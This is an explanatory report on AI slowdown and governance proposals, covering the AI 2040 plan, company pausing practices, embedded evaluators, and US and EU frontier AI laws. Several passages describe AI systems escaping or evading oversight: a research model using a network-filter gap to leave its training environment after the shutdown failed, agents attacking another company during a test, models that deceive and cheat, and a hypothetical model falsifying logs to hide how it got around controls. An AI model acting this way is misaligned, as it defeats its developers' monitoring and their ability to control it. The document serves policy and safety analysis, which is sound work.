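These are rough guesses, and AI 2040 says its authors are not security experts. If the guesses are right, full publication leaks less additional information than one might expect, because researchers already carry many of the ideas with them when they go home at night. AI 2040 accepts the extra leakage because it treats bad regulation as a greater danger than hidden projects. The choice is risky, though, because a government that stopped publishing could not take back what it had already published.

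Publication could also discourage some safety research. A company that must show everyone its results may avoid looking for bad behaviour in its own models.

Critics of the plan worry more about surveillance. Only models behind the frontier could run without a record of what users asked. The plan would also ban companies from releasing the weights of new advanced models, so people could not run the best AI on their own machines. By the 2030s most business and politics would pass through AI, and governments would have physical access to nearly all of that AI. AI 2040 argues that surveillance would be worse if countries raced, and concedes that only Plan S looks less threatening in this respect. It also says the plan would still work without the ban on open weights and with much more private use. If so, governments could drop the most intrusive parts and keep the rest.

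### Spreading AI widely

The third principle is that several companies in several countries should have AI of roughly equal ability. This follows largely from the first two, because competitors can catch up with a leader that moves slowly and publishes its methods. Kokotajlo wishes the AI companies would automate other jobs first and save "their own job for last". Instead they are automating their own work first, so their most powerful tools appear inside the companies before anyone else understands them.

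The plan would spread AI widely to stop one company or president from controlling the only powerful AI. This should also make war less likely, because a rival state would have less reason to strike first if its own companies were close behind. People whose government used AI for propaganda could turn to a foreign system.

Under the scenario's deal, the United States would give up much of its lead in algorithms, a real concession to China, and in exchange would keep a lead in compute. Kokotajlo considers such terms negotiable.

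Competition between AI companies wouldn't make people necessary again. In the scenario, most Americans lose their jobs and live on a dividend, so their influence depends on their votes and on how well they understand what governments do. The authors hope honest AI advisers will help with this. Kokotajlo admits that transparency and diffusion would not be enough to stop a president determined to become a dictator. He expects power to be less concentrated than if countries raced, but does not promise that it will be less concentrated than it is today.

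### Making progress reversible

A slowdown creates its own danger, because companies keep building data centres while it lasts. Kokotajlo estimates that if the deal collapsed, the race would restart with perhaps ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. AI progress would then be faster, because it depends heavily on compute.

For example, suppose compute doubles every year, which is roughly the limit that governments in the scenario eventually set. After five years the world would have 32 times as much. A training run that took a year at the start of the deal would then take about 11 days, if developers could divide the work perfectly among the extra chips. Governments would have less time to react than they would have had without the deal.

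The plan therefore has both sides destroy the data centres built since the deal if the deal fails, which leaves them with roughly the compute they started with. One method is to give each country a kill switch for the other's new data centres. Another is to build them abroad, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without killing anyone or attacking its rival's territory. The plan calls this mutually assured compute destruction. The threat should also help discourage both countries from breaking the deal, since their economies would depend more on the new data centres every year.

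Nobody can destroy an algorithm, however, so governments in the scenario try to get most of their progress from bigger training runs and as little as possible from better methods. Some methods would improve anyway, and the transparency rules would require their publication. If the deal collapsed, the world would go back to the chips of 2029 but keep the newer methods, which would make the old chips more dangerous than before.

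A contributor from Lightcone, whose staff spent months on the scenario, commented under AI Futures Project's announcement that they would prefer to restrict the supply of chips. Algorithms would still improve, but more slowly, because researchers would have less compute for experiments. The contributor thought this might gain 15 to 30 years. It would also leave fewer new data centres to destroy.

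Critics doubt that the threat of destruction would work as well as nuclear deterrence does. Both sides know that radar can detect a missile launch, but no similar signal would reveal a secret race to superintelligence, so leaders would have to rely on experts who disagree. A country might also destroy its rival's data centres for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, for example, China might gain from wrecking both countries' data centres. Either government would find it hard to accept that risk in peacetime, even if it took the danger from AI seriously.

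### From a stopgap to superintelligence

In the AI 2040 scenario, AI becomes the main issue of the 2028 American election. In 2029 a stopgap measure shuts down large-scale AI research for about six months, much as the treaty by Scher and colleagues would. The monitoring equipment is ready in 2030, and development resumes under the ceiling. Over a year or two, most other major countries join a group called the Consortium.

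Companies then move slowly towards AI that matches the best human experts in practically every profession and works faster and more cheaply than they do. They reach this level in the mid-2030s instead of 2030, and stop there. They can still make more copies of these AI systems, but can't build more capable ones.

Researchers use the pause to work on alignment, starting with what they call control. They assume an AI system might be hostile and try to make sure it can't do harm even if it is. AI systems from different companies monitor each other, and testers train some systems to evade the monitoring so that the testers can find and fix its gaps. Control gives researchers time to retrain the systems and study their inner workings, until the systems seem honest in every situation they can test.

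Huge numbers of these systems then do alignment research. Kokotajlo imagines a billion of them, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, and finds it plausible that they would solve alignment in a few years. Human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade. The best outcome would be a new kind of AI whose good behaviour people could prove mathematically.

According to Kokotajlo, researchers at MIRI expect the plan to fail before that. They think officials would approve AI systems that only seemed honest, and everything afterwards would depend on those systems' work. This is a serious weakness, because AI 2040 argues for a slowdown partly because capable AI might hide its goals. Control is supposed to limit the damage from such a mistake, but it is easier to stop an AI system from escaping than to notice that its research is subtly wrong.

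Governments could extend the pause, but in the story they don't need to, and superintelligence follows in 2040, soon after AI systems take over the nuclear weapons. Alexander says superintelligence comes so quickly only to keep the story moving. If trustworthy AI systems said they needed until 2100 to make superintelligence safe, he would give them that time.

This timetable could easily prove too slow. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, shortly before the president who would negotiate the deal takes office. He now favours starting with American regulation, which would slow China too, because Chinese companies build largely on American advances. One early rule might require companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers, leaving 20% for research and development.

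### The authors' odds

AI 2040 puts the chance that governments adopt Plan A, or something like it, at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo recalls that the estimated chance of total catastrophe, even if they do, is about 15%, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Together, these estimates imply a 4% to 17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe.

These are quick personal guesses, and the authors disagree with each other. But 15% is surprisingly high for a plan that its own designers recommend, and it is higher than the 10% that supporters of a halt consider intolerable. Kokotajlo argues that the alternatives are worse. He thinks AI systems are more likely than not to turn against people if the race continues.

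### Why not stop completely?

This defence works better against the racing plans than against Plan S. AI 2040's version of Plan S bans the creation of new AI models but lets companies keep running existing ones and build more data centres for them. Kokotajlo expects that even this would change the world over the next two decades about as much as the internet did. It would also avoid most of the upheaval in Plan A, which he counts as an advantage. AI Futures Project says Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

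AI 2040 still prefers Plan A to a full stop because it doubts that a full stop would last. A new president could cancel it, and the race would resume with the hardest problems still unsolved. Plan A uses the same years to build somewhat stronger AI under supervision and have it work on alignment, so the agreement does not have to last forever.

One reply is that governments powerful enough to carry out Plan A could dismantle the chip supply chain instead. They could destroy most AI chips, the factories that make them and the machines that print the finest circuits, then disperse the engineers who know how to rebuild them. If the agreement broke down, nobody could restart the race quickly. Inspectors would also find it easier to spot a new chip factory than a forbidden improvement to an algorithm.

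AI 2040 accepts that this might be as good as Plan A or better. Its main worry is a hidden project with, say, 100,000 chips. Under Plan A, such a project would be far behind the public ones, but in a world without other AI chips it could take the lead. By 2040 it might have improved its algorithms tenfold or a hundredfold and be a few years from automating AI research, while governments were still arguing about how to restart development. The AI 2040 team has tried to model such cases and doesn't think the answer is obvious.

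Supporters of dismantling the supply chain expect little damage outside the AI industry, apart from a stock market crash. That seems optimistic, since the most advanced factories also make chips for phones and ordinary computers. But their reply does weaken the case for Plan A, because the fear that a stop would collapse and the race would resume is much less persuasive if governments have dismantled the supply chain.

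Supporters of a longer stop also have to say what people would do with the time. One suggestion is to enhance human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide whether to build superintelligence. One AI 2040 author replied that enhancing most of the population would be very unlikely even within 60 years. Enhancing a few researchers might be possible sooner, but they might also build superintelligence faster.

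### Who decides what is safe?

The deal lets each government see what the other is doing and destroy its new data centres, but it has almost no provisions for settling a disagreement without going that far. In the scenario, a training practice counts as unsafe if most countries think so, "weighted by bargaining clout". Critics object that this just means the strongest countries get their way. International agreements normally replace some of that bargaining with rules, as the World Trade Organization does with its procedure for settling trade disputes.

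Small disputes could be very hard to settle. Suppose an Indian company publishes a training method that is meant to make its AI more pleasant to use. India's regulator approves it, but American academics suspect that the AI has also become more intelligent, even though its test scores have not changed. American officials would have to decide whether this was cheating while also dealing with complaints about other countries' AI systems and defending their own companies. Destroying data centres would be an absurd response, but ignoring many such cases could let AI exceed the ceiling.

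AI 2040 says its authors debated how much structure to propose and would welcome a better design. It argues that research transparency and the threat of destruction would be better than the present situation even if governments had to handle every dispute case by case. Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when officials who distrusted each other stayed in constant contact. He imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials working together this way.

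Under the treaty by Scher and colleagues, a deadlock leaves the halt in place. Such a rule is harder to write for a slowdown, because governments would have to decide every year what to permit. Adding a tie-breaking vote to Plan A would be difficult, since neither the United States nor China would want to be overruled by other countries.

The answer in AI 2040 is a reasonable defence of the plan's goals, but a weaker reason for a government to sign. A president who signed would be giving a rival the power to wreck a growing part of the economy, and would first want to know how the two countries would settle a dispute before the rival used that power.

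## Pacing by the companies: embedded evaluators and temporary pauses

The AI 2040 plan depends on a treaty that it considers unlikely. The leading AI companies have a less demanding idea, which they call pacing. They would keep training new models but improve them more slowly than they could, so that safety work has time to keep up. So far, each company has decided for itself when to slow down and by how much.

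### The employees' statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. A company or country that slows down alone risks losing to its competitors, and nobody has a way to slow all of them at once. *Pacing the Frontier* therefore asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

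The AI staff who signed the statement wanted the ability to slow down later if necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down now (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it.

Some signers wanted more. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, hoped companies would start designing the tools without waiting for the government. People who want a slowdown now and people who hope never to need one could both sign, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many signers would accept a slowdown.

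### Amodei's three steps

Less than seven weeks later, on 12 September, Amodei called for an actual slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A few days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said that companies might need to slow down, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*.

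Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because companies would not have known what to do with the time. Models then could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models do sometimes deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn from them. Amodei believes companies could greatly reduce the risk if they gained even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability and used it to work on alignment.

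The plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies.
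2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Under the pacing Amodei proposes, companies would spend long enough on each model to align and safeguard it, and evaluators would confirm that they had. He says this does not mean halting model training or technical progress. So far, Anthropic is bound only by the first step, giving evaluators access, which does not slow development by itself.

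### How much time could companies gain?

The second step of Amodei's September plan is close to what he had said in January 2026 would fail. He had called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if every company in the democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and that nobody had a meaningful way to enforce an agreement with them.

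The two positions are compatible only if the slowdown is small. Amodei wants to preserve the American lead, so American companies could delay by no more than that lead unless China slowed down too. Scher and colleagues put the lead at about six months, well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for. With fewer American advances to build on, Chinese companies might also slow down, as Kokotajlo expects, but it is unclear by how much. Most of the delay that Amodei wants therefore depends on an agreement with China, which in January he could not see how to get.

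### The antitrust problem

Even an agreement among American companies may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company can legally slow down on its own, but if several competitors agree to improve their products more slowly, a court could treat this much like an agreement to limit supply.

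Amodei suggested that the government could mediate, and that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that two days after the essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not intend to wait for a waiver. The following day, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

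On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement. The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies' safety fears are fake. They rely on public statements and press reports, so they still have to prove that executives who endorsed each other's ideas had made an agreement.

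The suit may discourage cooperation even if it fails. Felstead (2025) had warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that antitrust risk could deter companies from working together on safety even when this would clearly do good. In June 2026, Felstead argued in the legal publication Lawfare that the problem is most acute for a joint pause. Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". To act on that promise, it has to find out what its competitors are doing, and discussing this with them is legally risky.

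Lawyers and campaigners disagree about whether companies need an antitrust exemption to work together on safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers clearer guidance from the antitrust agencies as an alternative.

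*AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a bill from Senators Banks and Schiff that would create a narrow exemption for sharing information about threats. The exemption probably would not cover an agreement between companies on how fast to develop AI. The simplest solution may be a law that limits the pace directly, because companies would then not have to negotiate a limit with each other.

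### What companies have paused

Companies can pause their own work without any agreement, and two did in 2026. Most of the work they stopped was reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at practice tasks.

| Pause | Who decided | What stopped | How long | Who could check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, with the largest planned run on hold for longer | The public had only OpenAI's account |
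| OpenAI, September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, and running them with tools | 20 September to 1 October | The public had only OpenAI's account |
| Anthropic, after incidents of its own | Anthropic | Non-essential training, and changes to some training environments | Not reported | Not reported |

The August pause was OpenAI's first for safety reasons, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). It followed the Hugging Face incident and evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, requires extra safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level. A group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision.

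OpenAI thus acted on a rule it had written in advance. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company reported that this delayed its research, and estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored.

But the delay to Astra was short. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI was pausing work on the model. Five weeks later, customers were using Astra so heavily that OpenAI had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). OpenAI may have made Astra safe enough to sell in that time, but outsiders had little evidence to judge by. When Forlini wrote about the new safeguards in August, the company had not yet published a full technical account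 of the incident.

The September pause began after a research model used a gap in a network filter to contact a chatbot outside its training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff took about two and a half hours more to end the run by hand. OpenAI had announced procedures a month earlier under which staff should pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI abandoned that run and planned a new one with more work on alignment.

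The company also decided for itself when to resume. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, it says the pause ended on 1 October, but the news seems to have become public only on 23 October, when KSL published *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This helps only if the monitoring system or a person gives the order promptly.

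OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, a small fraction of the year or two that Amodei wants. The Beijing news site 千龙网 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer services ran normally during the September pause. Whatever their effect on safety, the pauses did not slow the spread of AI through the economy, and the public had no part in the decisions.

### Evaluators inside the companies

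Outside evaluators should make the next pause easier to check. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

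OpenAI's agreements came after both of its pauses had ended. With enough access, an assessor inside the company in September could have confirmed that training had stopped and investigated why the shutdown failed. METR now works inside both companies, so it could in principle tell each whether the other was keeping a promise to slow down. But Anthropic's conditional promise covers every developer near the frontier, so evaluators would need similar access at Google, Meta and the leading Chinese companies.

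### Should companies set their own pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf thinks every part of Amodei's plan benefits the company, which can revise any part that gets in its way.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires them, and that their work is effective because of the threat of heavy fines. Pay is another problem, since Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Evaluators who earn that much would probably depend on funders with a stake in Anthropic, while those who earn a fifth of that would eventually apply for a job there. Karpf expects something like the relationship between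 Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the energy company's accounting fraud. He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

OpenAI's pauses partly support Karpf. The company chose what to stop, tested its own fixes and decided when to start again. But it gave up research time to pause when no law forced it to, so companies do sometimes put safety before speed. They might be less willing to pause for months if a competitor were about to overtake them.

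One reply to Karpf is that voluntary evaluators can help prepare for a law. A government that wanted to limit the pace of AI development would need people who can tell from a company's records what it is training and how fast its models are improving, and companies would need secure ways to give them access. Embedded evaluators can work out now which records matter and what companies are likely to hide. Amodei also wants governments to make the arrangement compulsory, which would give evaluators the legal backing that Karpf says they lack.

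This is a good argument for starting early, but the evaluators depend on the companies' consent until Congress passes such a law, which it may never do. Companies that design the practice may also shape the law. For example, The Next Web reported in October that evaluators would need no licence under the draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress. Lawmakers could address some of Karpf's objections by paying evaluators from a public levy and barring them for some years from working for companies they had inspected.

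OpenAI also accepts that companies cannot do this alone. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes combining joint action by companies with government intervention, and promises detailed proposals on pacing "soon". Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If a regulator had to approve those documents, it could stop a run it thought unsafe, which is more than Amodei asks embedded evaluators to do.

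## Regulation while development continues

AI companies can revise or drop the safety practices they adopt voluntarily. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have made some of those practices mandatory, without limiting how fast companies build more capable models. Members of Congress have proposed letting the US government block models it considers too dangerous.

### The case for regulating without a pause

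Regulation lets people benefit from new models while governments learn how to control them. Amodei expects AI to help produce treatments for previously untreatable diseases. In medicine, he worries more about regulators slowing progress than about risks they might miss. A halt would probably delay some of these treatments, even with exemptions for medical research.

Rules written too early are also likely to aim at the wrong things. The Collingridge dilemma is that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Amodei says Anthropic has met this problem in its own safety policy. He thinks that under a rigid list of requirements for future models, 95% of the compliance work could go to requirements that hardly matter, while the list would leave out some of the biggest risks. Such mistakes are harder to fix in a law than in a company's policy.

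Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws first, so that governments could use the findings to write more precise rules. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly describes California's approach as a way to build evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology. By June 2026, Amodei thought the evidence justified binding safety standards, largely because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models pose real cybersecurity risks. He would accept even stricter measures if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

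This approach doesn't need China's agreement, since ordinary rules reduce a country's lead only slightly. It could also make a later slowdown easier, because the government would already have a list of developers, a channel for reports and some officials who understood those reports.

But regulators who learn from accidents need the first serious accident to be survivable. They also need time. Amodei worries that early government action is at least a year behind AI's progress. Illinois passed its audit law in July 2026, but companies do not have to hire auditors until 2028. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028.

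### Published frameworks and incident reports

The weakest rules require companies to disclose what they are doing about safety. California passed the first such law in the United States, SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

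California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires them to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, and how it protects its models' weights. It must also cover risks from models the company uses only internally.

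The company decides what the framework contains. It could promise never to release a model that helps people make biological weapons, or only to "consider appropriate safeguards". Because California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, a vague promise is legally safer than a strict one. Publishing the framework partly offsets this, since customers, journalists and competitors can see how vague it is.

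Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury
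- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

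The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, the best-known warning of 2026, shows how narrow these categories are. Because the attack did so little harm, it would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, and escaping from a test environment is not obviously deception. The law was meant to give officials early warning, but it may not have covered this incident.

The categories also leave out mass unemployment, concentrated power and the gradual loss of human influence. Frontier AI laws in New York and Illinois use the same definition of catastrophic risk, so all three laws are about survival much more than relevance.

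New York's law is a little stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will enforce the law and can require further disclosures, but it can't set safety standards that a model must meet.

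California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine one up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine would add about 0.2% to the computing cost of a frontier training run. Bad publicity or losing a government contract would probably worry a company more.

### Compulsory audits

A disclosure law is more useful if somebody checks the disclosures. Illinois became the first state to require such checks when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law uses California's computing and revenue thresholds and New York's fines and 72-hour deadline. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo yearly audits begin on 1 January 2028.

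The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars a company and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The company may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the audit's result. Auditors can see unredacted documents, though the company can require them to work on its premises and restrict their notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials are entitled only to the redacted copy.

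The Illinois audit tests whether the company did what the law and its own framework require. The auditor does not have to decide whether the framework is good enough or the model is safe, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. Embedded evaluators may learn more, but unlike Illinois auditors, they need the company's consent.

### A dangerous model in three states

Suppose a company with $2 billion in yearly revenue starts to train a model in January 2028. It plans to use 3 × 10²⁶ operations and does part of the work in each of the three states.

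A company can't legally develop a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a disclosure statement on file. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement only has to cover who owns the company, where its offices are and whom officials should contact. Neither law mentions refusing a statement on safety grounds, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

In April, the company's testers find that the model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The company doesn't have to report this as an incident, because nobody has been hurt and the model has deceived no one. If the company's framework forbids releasing such a model, the company must withhold it or change the framework. It can legally change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

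The company also sends each state a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. Officials might not learn about the weapon from the next summary, since the main danger comes from outside users.

In June, the model falsifies its activity logs while working on the company's software, to hide from staff that it has evaded their controls. This probably counts as a critical safety incident, which the company must report to New York and Illinois within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. Officials can read the report and pass it to other agencies, but none of the three laws lets them order the company to shut the model down.

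The company releases the model in August. It must publish a summary of its risk assessments by that day, but it doesn't need anyone's approval to release the model. The Illinois auditor might not report until months later, and the report will cover only whether the company followed the rules.

Officials could not have stopped the model under these laws at any point. If the company had reported everything honestly and kept to its framework, they could not even have fined it. They might have persuaded a judge to act under another law, such as one on public nuisance, but that would have been slow and uncertain. An employee could also have raised the alarm. California and Illinois protect safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities, but New York's Act has no similar section.

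### Europe's duties on general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act gives officials the power that the three states lack. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before the rules began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document how it works, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. The strictest duties cover models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk, although a developer can argue that its model is an exception. This threshold is a tenth of the American one. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass it. The developer must then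 test the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the weights and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice suggests reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

The Commission can evaluate a model itself and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict the model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

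| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Operations in training | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁵ for the strictest duties |
| Deadline for a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
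| Compulsory yearly audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Power to withdraw a model | No | No | No | Yes |

In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying other parts of the Act, including rules on AI in hiring and other high-risk uses, with some delayed until August 2028. The proposal did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

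The Commission could therefore order the company in the example to take its model off the European market. It could do much less if the company used the model only in its own American offices. A company automating its AI research might use its most capable model this way.

### Liability, licensing and the power to block a model

Legislators can also make developers pay for the harm their models cause. Ordinary negligence law requires a victim to show that the developer was careless, while strict liability makes the developer pay even if it was careful. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, had strict liability provisions and would have required testing and shutdown mechanisms, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Under the three state laws that passed, only the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty,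 so victims would have to rely on other laws.

An advantage of liability over detailed rules is that officials don't need to know which precautions work, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to find out itself.

Liability works badly for the largest risks, though, because a company can't pay more than it is worth, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Suppose a company worth $500 billion releases a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion. But the company can lose at most $500 billion, so its expected loss is only $5 billion, a twentieth of the expected damage.

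Licensing avoids this problem by requiring permission before anyone is harmed. The Sanders–Casar bill would make companies get federal approval before deploying an advanced system. If the government instead has only the power to block a model, a company may deploy it unless the government objects.

The difference between licensing and a blocking power matters most when nobody knows whether a model is safe, for example when testers can't tell whether it would escape its developer's control. A licensing authority could refuse permission because the developer hasn't shown that the model is safe, while an agency with only a blocking power might have to let it go ahead because the agency hasn't shown that it is dangerous. If tests for loss of control are as unreliable as supporters of a halt believe, such cases will be common, so strict licensing would work much like a pause and a blocking power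 would seldom stop anything.

Both tools can also come too late if they apply only to release. Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which regulators certify before they carry passengers. But an aircraft can't hurt anyone while it is being designed, and an AI model can do harm before release, as when OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test. Requiring a licence to begin training would address this risk better than requiring one to sell the finished model.

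### The proposals in Congress

In June 2026 Amodei called for compulsory testing of the most powerful models in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three risks. Under his proposal, the government could test models through an agency or authorise and inspect private evaluators to do it. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse its release, with safeguards against political favouritism. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* noted that the proposal went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington at the time.

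Congress had just begun to consider more modest regulation. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. By late July, Obernolte and Trahan had another bill before the House, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Restrepo (2026) wrote in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that it could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI.

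A separate bill from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). This power would apply to a model already running, so it could help if a danger appeared after release.

In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill of their own. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that the bill would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The bill would also let the government block the release of some unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decision in federal court. The senators still disagreed about who should run the safety tests and had not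 published any text.

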